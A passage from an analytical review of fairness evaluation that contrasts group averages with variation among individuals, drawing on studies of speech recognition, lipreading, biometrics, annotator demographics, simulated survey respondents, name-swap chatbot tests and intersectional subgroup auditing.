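About 82% of the ordinary speakers' utterances were sentences from the training data, compared with 14% of the professionals'. If the professionals had only read scripts, with the same mix of familiar and new sentences as the ordinary speakers, their error rate would have been about 15%. The gap between the two types of speaker would then have been about 9 points instead of 25. Roughly two-thirds of the gap came from what people said in the studio. The rest may not reflect a lasting difference between the speakers either, since an announcer may speak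 differently at home.

Park and colleagues argue that the spread comes from differences between the speakers rather than from the model. A second model, trained only on video from the front, ranked the 106 people in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.989). But both models processed the same recordings, so someone who spoke spontaneously was at a disadvantage with both, and the correlation can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the material.

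In a more informative experiment on personalisation, they chose twelve speakers with high error rates and trained a small add-on to the model for each one, using up to 29 minutes of that person's own video. The error rate fell by 3.6 points on average. The add-on removed 11% to 46% of the errors for ordinary speakers but only 7% to 10% for professionals. Nearly all the benefit came from adapting the part of the model that processes images. Adapting the part that produces text, using the speaker's own sentences, hardly helped. This suggests that the ordinary speakers' errors came partly from their faces and how they moved their lips, while the professionals' came mostly from unpredictable wording.

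Filming from above the mouth also raised the error rate by about six points, so holding the phone differently could help some users as much as personalisation.

The 6.17% error rate for ordinary speakers is probably lower than it would be in real use. The system is meant for ordinary people speaking spontaneously, and the corpus has no such recordings. If spontaneous speech raised their error rate as much as it raised the professionals', it would be about 25%. Users on a crowded train might also mouth words silently, whereas everyone in the studio spoke aloud. The study covers one language and one model design, so other lipreading systems may have a different spread.

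### Thirteen men from Bradford and Leicester

In a small sample, one or two people can create a gap between groups. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) used CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper model, to transcribe five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young British men, nine from Punjabi families and four from Anglo families.

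The average word error rate was 9.88%. Nine of the men had rates between 6% and 8.5%, and the lowest rate was 3.06%. Two were above 14%, and one, whom the study calls Matthew, had a rate of 32.39%. Without Matthew, the average would have been about 8%.

The three men with the highest error rates all came from Anglo families. Going by the published figures, the Anglo average was about 17% and the Punjabi average about 7%. Without Matthew, the Anglo average would be about 12%.

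The three also had different problems. Many of the errors for Jake, who came from Bradford, involved his regional accent, such as leaving out "the" in "sit in the park". Matthew and another man, Andy, articulated loosely, and Matthew often broke off or repeated words. Nihal, who had the best transcript, spoke nearly as fast as Matthew but much more clearly. No single feature predicted the error rate across all 13 men. Training on more Yorkshire speech might help Jake but would be unlikely to help Andy, who came from Leicester and whose trouble was articulation.

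Wormald and Harrington consider Matthew's speech to be at the limit of what a system can reasonably handle, and say the errors in his transcript don't necessarily show where the system could improve. That explanation is fair, but it wouldn't help Matthew if the police used such a transcript of his interview. With only one recording of each man, the study can't show whether Matthew always speaks this way. The researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting the system's output, so they may have missed some errors.

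### Speakers with dysarthria

Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders in which neurological damage impairs control of the muscles used for speaking. Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 on eight people with the condition. Averaging their published results over the eight systems gives these word error rates:

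| Severity | Each person's word error rate |
|---|---|
| Mild | 2%, 3% |
| Moderate | 16%, 31% |
| Severe | 49%, 59%, 60%, 78% |

The four people with severe dysarthria differ by up to 28 points, but the groups don't overlap. Someone with mild dysarthria can reasonably expect a result close to the group's average. This is partly because the severity labels that came with the recordings reflect how hard each person is to understand, which is close to what the test measures.

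The system with the best group average may not be the best for every member. AssemblyAI had the lowest average error rate for the four people with severe dysarthria, but Whisper's error rate was seven points lower for one of them. Some of that difference may be due to chance.

A person's score is also an average and can mislead in the same way. The systems transcribed about 10% of utterances from people with severe dysarthria perfectly, but 28% had the maximum error rate of 100%. For a user with an error rate of 50%, a system may therefore get some sentences exactly right and others completely wrong, rather than getting half the words wrong in every sentence.

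All of these figures are rough because they come from only eight people. One of the speakers with severe dysarthria supplied only 20 utterances, and the speakers didn't all read the same sentences.

### Two large Indian benchmarks

A bigger sample doesn't help readers see the spread within groups if nobody reports it. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 speech systems on 306,230 utterances from 36,691 people in 15 languages. They describe the differences by gender, age and income as small. But men's error rates were about 3 to 4 points higher than women's, which is not negligible when even the best system had an average error rate of about 14%.

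Error rates differed far more by place, with averages ranging from about 4% in the district of Nainital to 44% in Mannarakkat. Speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a central Indian language, had error rates of 55% to 65% if they lived in the southern state of Tamil Nadu.

The benchmark doesn't report how much individual speakers differ. On average, each person contributed eight utterances, or less than a minute of speech, which is little data for scoring one person. But Kannada and Odia had about 40 utterances per speaker, enough for a useful estimate of the spread between speakers. The published demographic comparisons also average over languages, so a gap in one language could cancel out an opposite gap in another. Because the team discarded recordings with poor sound, some of the people most likely to get bad transcripts may be missing.

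A second benchmark had a similar pattern. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, found that the error rate of one model, IndicConformer, varied by less than two points across age groups, between types of area and between men and women, but ranged from 4.6% to 54.9% across districts. With only about 14 speakers per district, chance probably exaggerates the extremes. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the variation, because three of the worst districts, with rates of 48% to 55%, are close together in northern Karnataka, while Hassan, in the south of the same state, had 18%.

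If whole districts are that far apart, some individuals must be at least as far apart. How much neighbours differ remains unknown.

### Doddington's zoo

Researchers in face, voice and iris recognition have long had names for users with unusual results. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) traces these names to Doddington and colleagues, who sorted speakers into sheep, goats, lambs and wolves. The scheme, known as Doddington's zoo, has since spread to other biometric systems.

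These systems compare two samples and produce a match score. The score is "genuine" if both samples come from the same person and "impostor" if they come from different people. Sheep are the ordinary users, whom the system recognises easily. Goats have low genuine scores, so the system often rejects them. Lambs are easy to impersonate and wolves are good at impersonating others, so both get high impostor scores.

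A few goats (people the system often fails to recognize) can account for most of a system's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 employees unlock a door with their faces, and the system rejects 30 of them half the time and the other 970 only 0.5% of the time. The average rejection rate is 2%, but those 30 people get about three-quarters of the rejections. As *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) points out, the mix of user types in a dataset affects the measured accuracy. Two samples with the same age, sex and race makeup could therefore give different averages because one happens to contain more goats.

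In *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020), the goats are the 15 people out of 568 with the lowest genuine scores. Fifteen people would rank lowest even if all 568 had the same true score, so ranking lowest once doesn't prove that someone is a real goat. A better test would be to take new photographs and see whether the same people ranked lowest again.

The labels also depend on the system. *Watchlist Risk Assessment* notes that the goats in face recognition are different people from the goats in fingerprint recognition. In *The Biometric Menagerie*, people's categories changed with the system's settings across 12 tests on one set of iris images. Someone whom one system often rejects may have no trouble with another, so "goat" describes how a person fares with a particular system, not a type of person.

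Outside speech and biometrics, recommender systems can also be scored separately for each user, and *Stairway to Fairness* found larger differences within groups than between them. Clinical prediction is harder to study this way because each patient usually has only one diagnosis for the system to get right or wrong.

### Gaps compared with spread

The published figures allow rough calculations of the between-group share for four of these comparisons.

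| Comparison | Average error rates | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|
| Lipreading: women, men | 14.5%, 14.8% | close to zero |
| Commercial speech recognition: white, Black speakers | 19%, 35% | about a fifth |
| Lipreading: ordinary speakers, professionals | 6%, 31% | at least a third |
| Dysarthria: mild, moderate, severe | 3%, 23%, 62% | about nine-tenths |

The share for white and Black speakers describes variance between snippets. It would probably be higher for person-level scores, because averaging each speaker's snippets removes some of the noise. Even with a share of a fifth, the rate of very bad transcripts differed 14-fold between the two groups. The dysarthria figure comes from only eight people.

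The share is high when the grouping is closely tied to what makes the task hard. Severity of dysarthria is almost a direct measure of that difficulty, and the Korean professionals had a harder task. Race is less closely tied to difficulty because Black speakers differ in how much of the dialect they use. Gender had almost nothing to do with difficulty in the lipreading data, but it can matter much more elsewhere. In the 2020 study, the error rates for Black men and Black women were 11 points apart.

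The share of variance explained also depends on the error measure. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) analysed about 185,000 recordings with four speech models. Speakers' age, sex, native language and speech disorders, together with sound quality, recording length, dataset and model, explained 4% of the variance in word error rate. The same factors explained 29% of the variance in a measure that penalises a wrong word less if its meaning is close to that of the right word.

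## Demographic labels as stand-ins for people in language-model evaluation

Speech researchers can score a person directly because they have that person's recordings. Evaluations of language models often use a demographic label in place of an individual. For example, researchers tell a model that a rater is a 40-year-old woman and ask it to predict her opinion, or they give a chatbot a woman's name and check whether its answer changes. The value of the result depends on how much researchers can learn from the label about the people it covers.

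### Predicting how a person will judge a text

Developers train content filters and chatbots on texts that human raters have labelled as toxic, polite, safe and so on. Raters often disagree, and several studies have found that average ratings differ by age, gender or race. Many researchers therefore hoped that a model would predict someone's ratings better if it were given that person's demographics.

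Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans had given to 22,360 online comments. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that rater's own labels. They then inserted a layer for each demographic group, shared by all its members. The added layers might help simply by making the model bigger, so they also trained a version with people randomly shuffled among the groups.

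The table gives the results by gender. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model finds most of both the toxic and non-toxic labels with few wrong guesses.

| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant, including when the researchers grouped people by age, education or sexual orientation.

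All three versions had already learned from each person's own labels, so the experiment shows only that groups add little to individual data. Groups may still be informative when individual data are missing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two can differ. Suppose the variance in people's ratings of the same text is 100 units. Of these, 3 come from average differences between demographic groups, 27 from lasting differences in strictness between members of the same group, and 70 from everything else, such as how someone reacts to one particular comment. If all three parts are normally distributed, a forecaster's remaining uncertainty about one person's strictness is as follows:

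| What the forecaster knows | Remaining variance in strictness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| The person's group | 27 |
| One of the person's ratings | 21 |
| 17 of the person's ratings | 3.6 |
| 17 ratings and the group | 3.6 |

A single rating is more informative than the demographic label, and after 17 ratings the label makes almost no difference. The raters in the 2023 study gave about 22 ratings each, three-quarters of which went into training, so the last two rows roughly match their situation.

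Noise lowers the share of variance that lies between groups, as it does with person-level scores. The group accounts for 3% of the variance in single ratings but 10% of the variance in strictness (3 out of 30).

### Profiles that identify one person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. The five tasks were to judge how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The model received the text either alone or with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both.

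When the researchers tested the model on new texts rated by people it had seen in training, demographics improved its predictions in all five tasks. Raters' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the numbers brought no substantial further gain. When they tested the model on raters it had never seen, the gain from demographics was negligible. An identification number can't help with a new rater, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to rate.

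This is probably because a detailed profile often belongs to only one person. Ten age bands, five racial groups, two genders and six levels of education would make 600 combinations, more than twice the 262 people who rated offensiveness. Suppose the data contain a single Asian man in his early sixties with a doctorate, and he finds nearly everything offensive. The model can learn to predict "offensive" whenever it sees that profile. This works for his next rating but may be quite wrong for another Asian man of his age, because the model has learned only about one person.

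To check this, the researchers compared raters with unique demographic profiles to raters with the most common ones. Including demographics improved predictions considerably for raters with unique profiles, but not consistently for those with common ones. A claim that demographics improve prediction is therefore hard to interpret unless the model was tested on raters who were not in its training data.

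### How much of the disagreement demographics explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted mixed-effects models to ten sets of ratings and found that the raters' recorded characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The highest figure came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour, such as media habits, as well as demographics. In datasets with only basic demographics, the maximum was 9.7%. Differences between the texts explained far more, up to about 70%.

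For comparison, when they applied the method to a survey question on how Americans voted for president in 2012, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variance. A label's usefulness depends on the question, since someone's vote is much easier to predict than their opinion of a rude comment.

More recent work gives similar figures for offensiveness. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of the same text in three datasets. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. By the formula for the between-group share, knowing a characteristic that explains 6.2% of the variation would narrow the likely range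 of a person's rating by only about 3%.

The researchers also gave demographic profiles to nine language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the nine is among the strongest models of late 2026. Accuracy on individual ratings barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.9% at best. But the mean squared error between the average prediction for each text and the raters' average fell from 0.191 to about 0.13.

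They explain the contrast with a formula. If $n$ people rate a text, the expected squared error of the average prediction is

$$E\big[(\bar{\hat y}-\bar y)^2\big]=E\big[(\bar{\hat y}-\bar p)^2\big]+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Here $\bar{\hat y}$ is the average prediction, $\bar y$ is the average rating, and $\bar p$ is the average expected from the text and the raters' demographics. The variance $\sigma^2$ comes from individual differences that demographics can't predict. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.20 and using demographics reduces the model's error, $E[(\bar{\hat y}-\bar p)^2]$, from 0.03 to 0.02. For one person, the total error falls from 0.23 to 0.22, which is hard to notice. For the average of 50 people, it falls from 0.034 to 0.024, a reduction of nearly 30%.

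The formula is right, but it may not explain all of the improvement. Without profiles, the models overestimated agreement among raters. For 37% of the texts, they predicted that fewer than one rater in ten would be offended, when this was true of only 17%. With profiles, they predicted this for about 26%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the profiles leading the models to predict more varied reactions, regardless of whom the profiles described. Shuffling the profiles among raters, as in the 2023 toxicity study, would help separate the two effects.

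If demographics explain so little, something else about people must explain more. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared several ways of describing a rater $r$ to a model. They measured the usable information in a description $g(r)$ as the amount by which it reduced the model's prediction error on people it had not seen in training:

$$I = H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,g(r)),$$

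where $H$ is the average prediction loss, $X$ is the text or question and $Y$ is the rating. Examples of the person's earlier ratings were the most informative. Next came a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that a language model had written from those examples. It kept more than 70% of their usable information in the four large datasets. Demographics generally added little. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where party allegiance was one of the characteristics and predicted answers well.

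Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into a few clusters by values, and the clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. That recalls Voas and Williamson's advice to build an area classification for the task at hand. However, a new rater has to supply some ratings before anyone can assign them to a cluster, and until then their age or gender may be the only information available.

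### Where the label is informative

Groups can differ greatly in how they judge particular texts but very little on average. Suppose one text in ten attacks a group, and its members flag those texts as toxic 30 percentage points more often than other people do. If everyone judges the remaining texts alike, the average gap is only 3 points. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their data covered toxicity in general, and they expected group-specific model layers to help more with texts about the groups. They cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that LGBTQ raters tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other raters did.

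*Who and What?* (2026) supports this with an analysis of offensiveness ratings from several countries. About 40% of the effects that survived statistical selection were interactions between cues in the wording and characteristics of the rater. The only characteristic that mattered by itself was how much weight raters gave to caring for others in a questionnaire on moral intuitions, which is an attitude, not a demographic trait.

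Studies also disagree about whether demographics improve predictions. In 2023, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while rater identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. In their 2025 paper, Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences between datasets and model designs might explain this result. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) responds directly to the 2023 toxicity study. It reports that combinations of attributes contribute substantially to explaining ratings, even if single attributes do not. This is plausible because a man's experience may depend on his education, which a single attribute can't capture. But the more attributes a combination includes, the closer it comes to identifying one person, so the gain is evidence about groups only if it holds for new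 raters.

When evaluators know nothing else about a person, the group average is a reasonable starting estimate. The person's own answers should gradually replace it, as in shrinkage estimation.

Labels are also needed to find out whose judgements a model's ratings resemble. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) ranks raters by how similar their ratings are to a model's and calculates what share of each group falls in the closest quarter. In most of its comparisons, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the least similar to the models, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were the most similar. Reporting a share rather than an average makes it clear that a group can contain both people whose ratings are close to the model's and people whose ratings are far from them.

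The size of such gaps can be misleading, though, because it can depend on how many people from each group rated a text. Five raters from one group will usually choose several different points on a scale, whereas a single rater gives one point that the model either matches or misses. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports a check that kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the gaps shrank substantially and a few changed direction. For instruction-trained models, the gaps also shrank, but the racial gaps kept their direction in every model.

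### Simulated respondents

Some researchers and companies replace survey participants with a language model that plays a member of a demographic group. For this to work, a hundred simulated women would have to disagree with one another about as much as a hundred real women do.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants covering 16 identities. They asked open questions, such as what people thought about immigration or what it was like to be a woman in America, and collected 100 answers from each group and each model. On nearly all of their diversity measures, the models' answers varied less than the human ones. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, the 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell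 into only three.

One of those measures compares unlike things, because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models'. The models' answers also varied less on the measures based on wording and meaning, which don't have this problem. Asked about being non-binary, the models tended to describe how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. The human participants included someone who used both "he" and "they" and someone who wrote about disputes over who counts as non-binary.

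The researchers trace this to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. If 60% of a group hold one opinion and 40% another, a model that always gives the likelier answer makes the group look unanimous. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's.

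For some groups, the simulations also resembled outsiders' impressions more than members' own accounts. When prompted to give an opinion on immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 first wrote that it couldn't see the crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect on rating tasks, where they consider simulated participants less harmful.

These models are now old, and newer ones may vary more. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues found excessive agreement in 2026, which suggests that the tendency has not disappeared. Simulated respondents are likely to make within-group spread look too small, so they are a poor way to estimate it until someone has compared the spread of the model's answers with that of real group members.

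### Swapping names in prompts

Other evaluations use labels to test how a model treats its users. The evaluator sends the same prompt several times, changing only the user's name or stated identity.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of this kind at OpenAI. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time a name was available in about 15% of chats. The researchers had six OpenAI models answer 1.1 million real prompts for users with typically female or male names, or names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. They then used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

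One user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can refer to a field of education or a field of engineering. A chatbot might suggest teaching projects to Jessica and engineering projects to William. But its answers vary from one attempt to the next even under the same name, so a single pair proves nothing. The researchers therefore calculated a net rate,

$$H(A,B)=E_x\big[h_F(x)-h_R(x)\big],$$

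where $h_F(x)$ is the chance that a pair of answers to prompt $x$ fits a harmful stereotype and $h_R(x)$ is the chance that it fits the reverse. If both names get each kind of answer half the time, both chances are 25% and the net rate is zero. If women get the teaching projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the chances are 36% and 16%, and the net rate is 20%.

Across random chats, the net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. The stereotype results for race are less certain because GPT-4o's judgements matched human ones less well than they did for gender. The correlation between GPT-4o's and human judgements was 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names.

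This design is good at detecting whether a model reacts to the label itself. Both groups get identical prompts, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the name. For the same reason it leaves out much of what could make real users' experiences differ. Let $q_A(x)$ and $q_B(x)$ be the quality of the answer to prompt $x$ under a name from group A or B, and let $x\sim A$ mean that members of A wrote the prompts. The gap between real users is then

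$$E_{x\sim A}[q_A(x)]-E_{x\sim B}[q_B(x)] = E_{x\sim A}[q_A(x)-q_B(x)]+\Big(E_{x\sim A}[q_B(x)]-E_{x\sim B}[q_B(x)]\Big).$$

The term $E_{x\sim A}[q_A(x)-q_B(x)]$ is the effect of the name on a fixed set of prompts, the kind of effect a name-swap test estimates. The part in large brackets comes from differences in what the groups write, so swapping names can't detect it.

Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly for users fluent in English and 75% for users who are not, regardless of their names. If 40% of group A and 5% of group B are not fluent, the groups' average accuracies are 84% and about 89%. A name-swap test would detect neither this gap between the groups nor the 15-point gap between fluent and non-fluent members of the same group. Eloundou and colleagues say that their name-swap method cannot detect the effects of writing style or choice of topic.

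The test compares groups without following individual users, so its spread is across prompts. A net rate of 0.1% could mean that every user has a rate of 0.1%, or that one user in 20 has a rate of 2% and the rest have a rate of zero. Some variation between users is likely because rates differ between tasks, and a person who asks for stories every day will encounter more stereotypes than one who only debugs code. To measure this variation, an evaluator would need to know which prompts came from the same person.

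Tests with stated identities have the same limits. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, cited by Eloundou and colleagues, found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with less education or weaker English. These users, too, were written profiles placed next to multiple-choice questions, and the profile was the same for every question.

Swapping identities can also produce meaningless test items. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, criticises a well-known benchmark for applying every stereotype to every group. For example, the benchmark took the claim that women should not be in science and engineering and applied it to Asians, although this isn't a stereotype about Asians and may be the opposite of one.

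### Variation within an invented subgroup

Changing the wording of a prompt as well as the label might seem to bring the missing people back. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, tried this and proposed a measure of variability inside each subgroup. They define "subgroup sensitivity" as

$$H(\hat Y\mid X,t,g),$$

the entropy of the model's answer $\hat Y$ once the task $t$, the subgroup $g$ and the exact wording $X$ are fixed. Entropy is zero if the answer is always the same and, for a yes-or-no question, reaches one bit if both answers are equally likely.

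They describe this as the variability a model shows when it meets a subgroup's ways of phrasing a request. But because the wording is fixed, the formula captures only how much the answer changes when the same prompt is run again. The full variability has two parts:

$$H(\hat Y\mid t,g)=H(\hat Y\mid X,t,g)+I(\hat Y;X\mid t,g).$$

The mutual information $I(\hat Y;X\mid t,g)$ measures how much the answer depends on the wording. If a model always answers "yes" to three of five wordings and always "no" to the other two, the sensitivity is zero but the mutual information is 0.97 bits, because people who phrase the question differently can get opposite answers. This part of the variation could reflect differences between users, just as recordings of different people can reveal differences between speakers that repeated runs on one recording cannot.

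In their main experiment, a small model called OpenThinker2-7B guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Supposed author of the prompt | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 70% | 0.04 |
| White man | 70% | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 60% | 0.28 |
| Black man | 75% | 0.09 |

The paper doesn't spell out how the researchers calculated these sensitivities. They had another language model, Llama 2 13B, rewrite each question as if a person of a given race and gender had asked it. No Black or white women took part, although the figures, taken at face value, suggest that the model is seven times as erratic with Black women as with white women.

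In their own example, the version attributed to a white man is in formal English and lists the person's age, occupation and working hours. The version attributed to a Black woman opens with "Hey girl", uses the word "edumacation", and then breaks off into Llama's apology for the stereotyped language. As printed, it omits those details, so OpenThinker had to predict income from almost no information about the person, and its wrong answer is little evidence of how it treats Black women.

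The 0.28 therefore describes how one model responds to another model's caricature. Measuring how service varies among Black women would require prompts written by many Black women. Each would need to write several, so that evaluators could separate lasting differences between the women from chance differences between prompts.

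## Smaller subgroups, individual-level criteria and the case for group averages

If the average score for Black women is a poor guide to a particular Black woman's results, an obvious response is to divide the group further by age, region or dialect. Researchers have also tried to guarantee good results for a very large number of overlapping subgroups at once, and to replace group criteria with individual ones. Defenders of the group average reply that its purpose is to show whether a system puts a whole group at a disadvantage, not to describe individuals.

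### Splitting groups further

A classifier can look fair on each attribute separately and still treat people with a particular combination of attributes badly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided equally by race and gender, and a classifier that approves all Black men, all white women and nobody else. It approves half of all men, women, Black people and white people, but no Black women or white men. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen without anyone intending it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments by Kearns and colleagues found that common methods for making classifiers fairer often met the target for each attribute while violating it substantially for combinations.

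Testing every combination would catch this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A test with 10,000 people would have about ten per cell if they were spread evenly, which they never are. Suppose the four values of each attribute are split 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the attributes are statistically independent. The largest cell would then have about 780 people, but only 56 cells would have an expected count of 35 or more, the number that Herron and colleagues calculated for detecting a ten-point gap. Nearly 390 cells would have an expected count below one. About 40% of the people would be in cells with an expected count below 35.

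Even an enormous sample would not make the people in a cell alike. In the invented example of two groups averaging 100 and 94, the standard deviation was 12.4 for all users and 12 within each group. Suppose five yes-or-no attributes each matter as much as group membership does in that example, and their effects add up. Crossing all five gives 32 cells, and the standard deviation inside each cell is still about 10.4.

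Speicher and colleagues prove that crossing attributes can never reduce the between-group part of their unfairness measure. But that part can rise simply because the groups get smaller. If an evaluator put 10,000 people into 1,024 groups at random, differences between the group averages would account for about 10% of the variance in their scores, and with one person per group they would account for all of it.

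A partial remedy for small cells is the kind of multilevel model that Evans and colleagues describe in their tutorial, which borrows information from the rest of the data. For person $i$ in cell $c$, the model is

$$y_{ic}=m_c+u_c+e_{ic},\qquad u_c\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_u^2),\qquad e_{ic}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_e^2).$$

Here $m_c$ is the score expected from adding up the separate effects of the cell's attributes, $u_c$ is whatever is peculiar to the combination, and $e_{ic}$ is the difference between the person and the cell. The estimate for a cell with $n_c$ people and an observed average of $\bar y_c$ is

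$$m_c+k_c(\bar y_c-m_c),\qquad k_c=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2/n_c}.$$

This is shrinkage again, applied to cells. Suppose the model predicts 90 from a cell's attributes, the cell's members average 80, $\sigma_u$ is 3 and $\sigma_e$ is 12. The estimate is about 81 with 100 members but 88 with four. The model therefore raises few false alarms about tiny cells, but it also understates real differences. This weakness matters because intersectionality, as Wang explains, is the idea that Black women can suffer a harm distinct from racism and sexism added together. The term $u_c$ represents this kind of harm, and the model shrinks it most in the smallest groups.

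Wang thinks fears of an "exploding subgroup" problem are exaggerated, because the purpose of a test should decide which groups it covers. When the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality, she needed only four groups, Black and white women and men, to make her point. A test for illegal discrimination needs only the legally protected attributes. This advice is sensible for evaluators who already know where a system is likely to fail, but others tend to fall back on customary categories, which can be too broad.

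### Broad race categories in a Boston hospital

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, tested the usual American racial categories on records of 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to one Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients could choose Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, or something more specific, such as Chinese, Cape Verdean or Brazilian. This gave four broad groups and 26 finer ones, counting the patients who chose only a broad category as groups of their own.

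The researchers trained models to predict three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or a move to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. They scored each model in four ways, including its false positive and false negative rates. For each of the 12 combinations of outcome and score, they calculated the standard deviation across the four broad groups and the average standard deviation across the finer groups within each broad group. The standard deviation across the finer groups was larger on average in nine of the 12 combinations, sometimes more than twice as large.

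Small groups have noisier scores, and that noise alone could make the differences among finer groups look larger. To check, Movva and colleagues cut the broad groups down to the average size of the finer ones and repeated the comparison. The result held for the same nine.

A broad average can hide differences between the smaller groups within it. The hospital's coding counts Brazilian patients as white, but they were admitted less often than white patients in general, and the model missed a larger share of those who needed admission. The same input can also mean different things in different groups. In three of the four broad groups, the relationship between nurses' severity ratings on arrival and death or intensive care varied among the finer groups.

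The comparison weights every finer group equally, from the 250 Cuban patients to the 117,000 white patients who chose nothing more specific. Those 117,000 make up more than 90% of white patients, so for most white patients the broad average is close to their finer group's average. Weighting by number of patients would make the differences among the finer white groups considerably smaller. All of these differences are between groups, so they don't show how much prediction quality varies from one Brazilian patient to another.

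### Searching the data for badly served groups

Evaluators can also let the data suggest the groups. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method that psychologists use to find test questions that are unfairly hard for some people. To check for differences by age, for example, FairTree puts the $n$ test cases in order of age and adds up the errors along the way:

$$W(t)=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor nt\rfloor}\big(R_{(i)}-\bar R\big).$$

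$R_{(i)}$ is the prediction minus the true value for the $i$-th case in the ordering, $\bar R$ is the average of these errors, $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. If the errors are unrelated to age, $W$ stays near zero. If $W$ moves more than about 1.36 from zero in either direction, the difference is significant at the 5% level, and FairTree splits the data at the age where $W$ is furthest from zero. It then looks for further splits in each part, so nobody has to choose age bands in advance.

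FairTree runs a similar test on the squared errors, which detects changes in how widely the errors vary. In Debelak's example, a program that marks essays might give all non-native speakers marks that are too low, or it might mark some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. A comparison of average errors can miss the arbitrary marking because marks that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

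FairTree is one of the few tools for auditing groups that look at spread as well as averages. But if each student wrote only one essay, we can't tell whether the program would mark the same students badly again. FairTree can also find only groups that the recorded attributes describe. If the program has trouble with an unusual sentence structure and nobody recorded sentence structure, FairTree can't identify the students who use that structure as a group.

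### Fairness for every subgroup in a large class

Kearns and colleagues set a stricter target, which is to satisfy a fairness condition for every group in a large class at once, such as every combination of protected attributes. For false positives, their condition is

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g)\le\gamma\qquad\text{for every group } g \text{ in the class}.$$

$\alpha(g)$ is the fraction of the whole population that belongs to group $g$ and has a negative true label. $\beta(g)$ is the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the tolerance.

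Multiplying the gap by the size of the group gives smaller groups less protection. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, a group with $\alpha=0.5$ can have a false positive rate at most 2 percentage points from the overall rate. With $\alpha=0.1$ the limit is 10 points. With $\alpha=0.01$ there is effectively no limit, because no gap can exceed 100 points.

The allowance for small groups makes the target achievable. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are at least $2^d$ groups, but the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to $d$. Tiny cells that an ordinary test can't measure still get almost no protection under this target.

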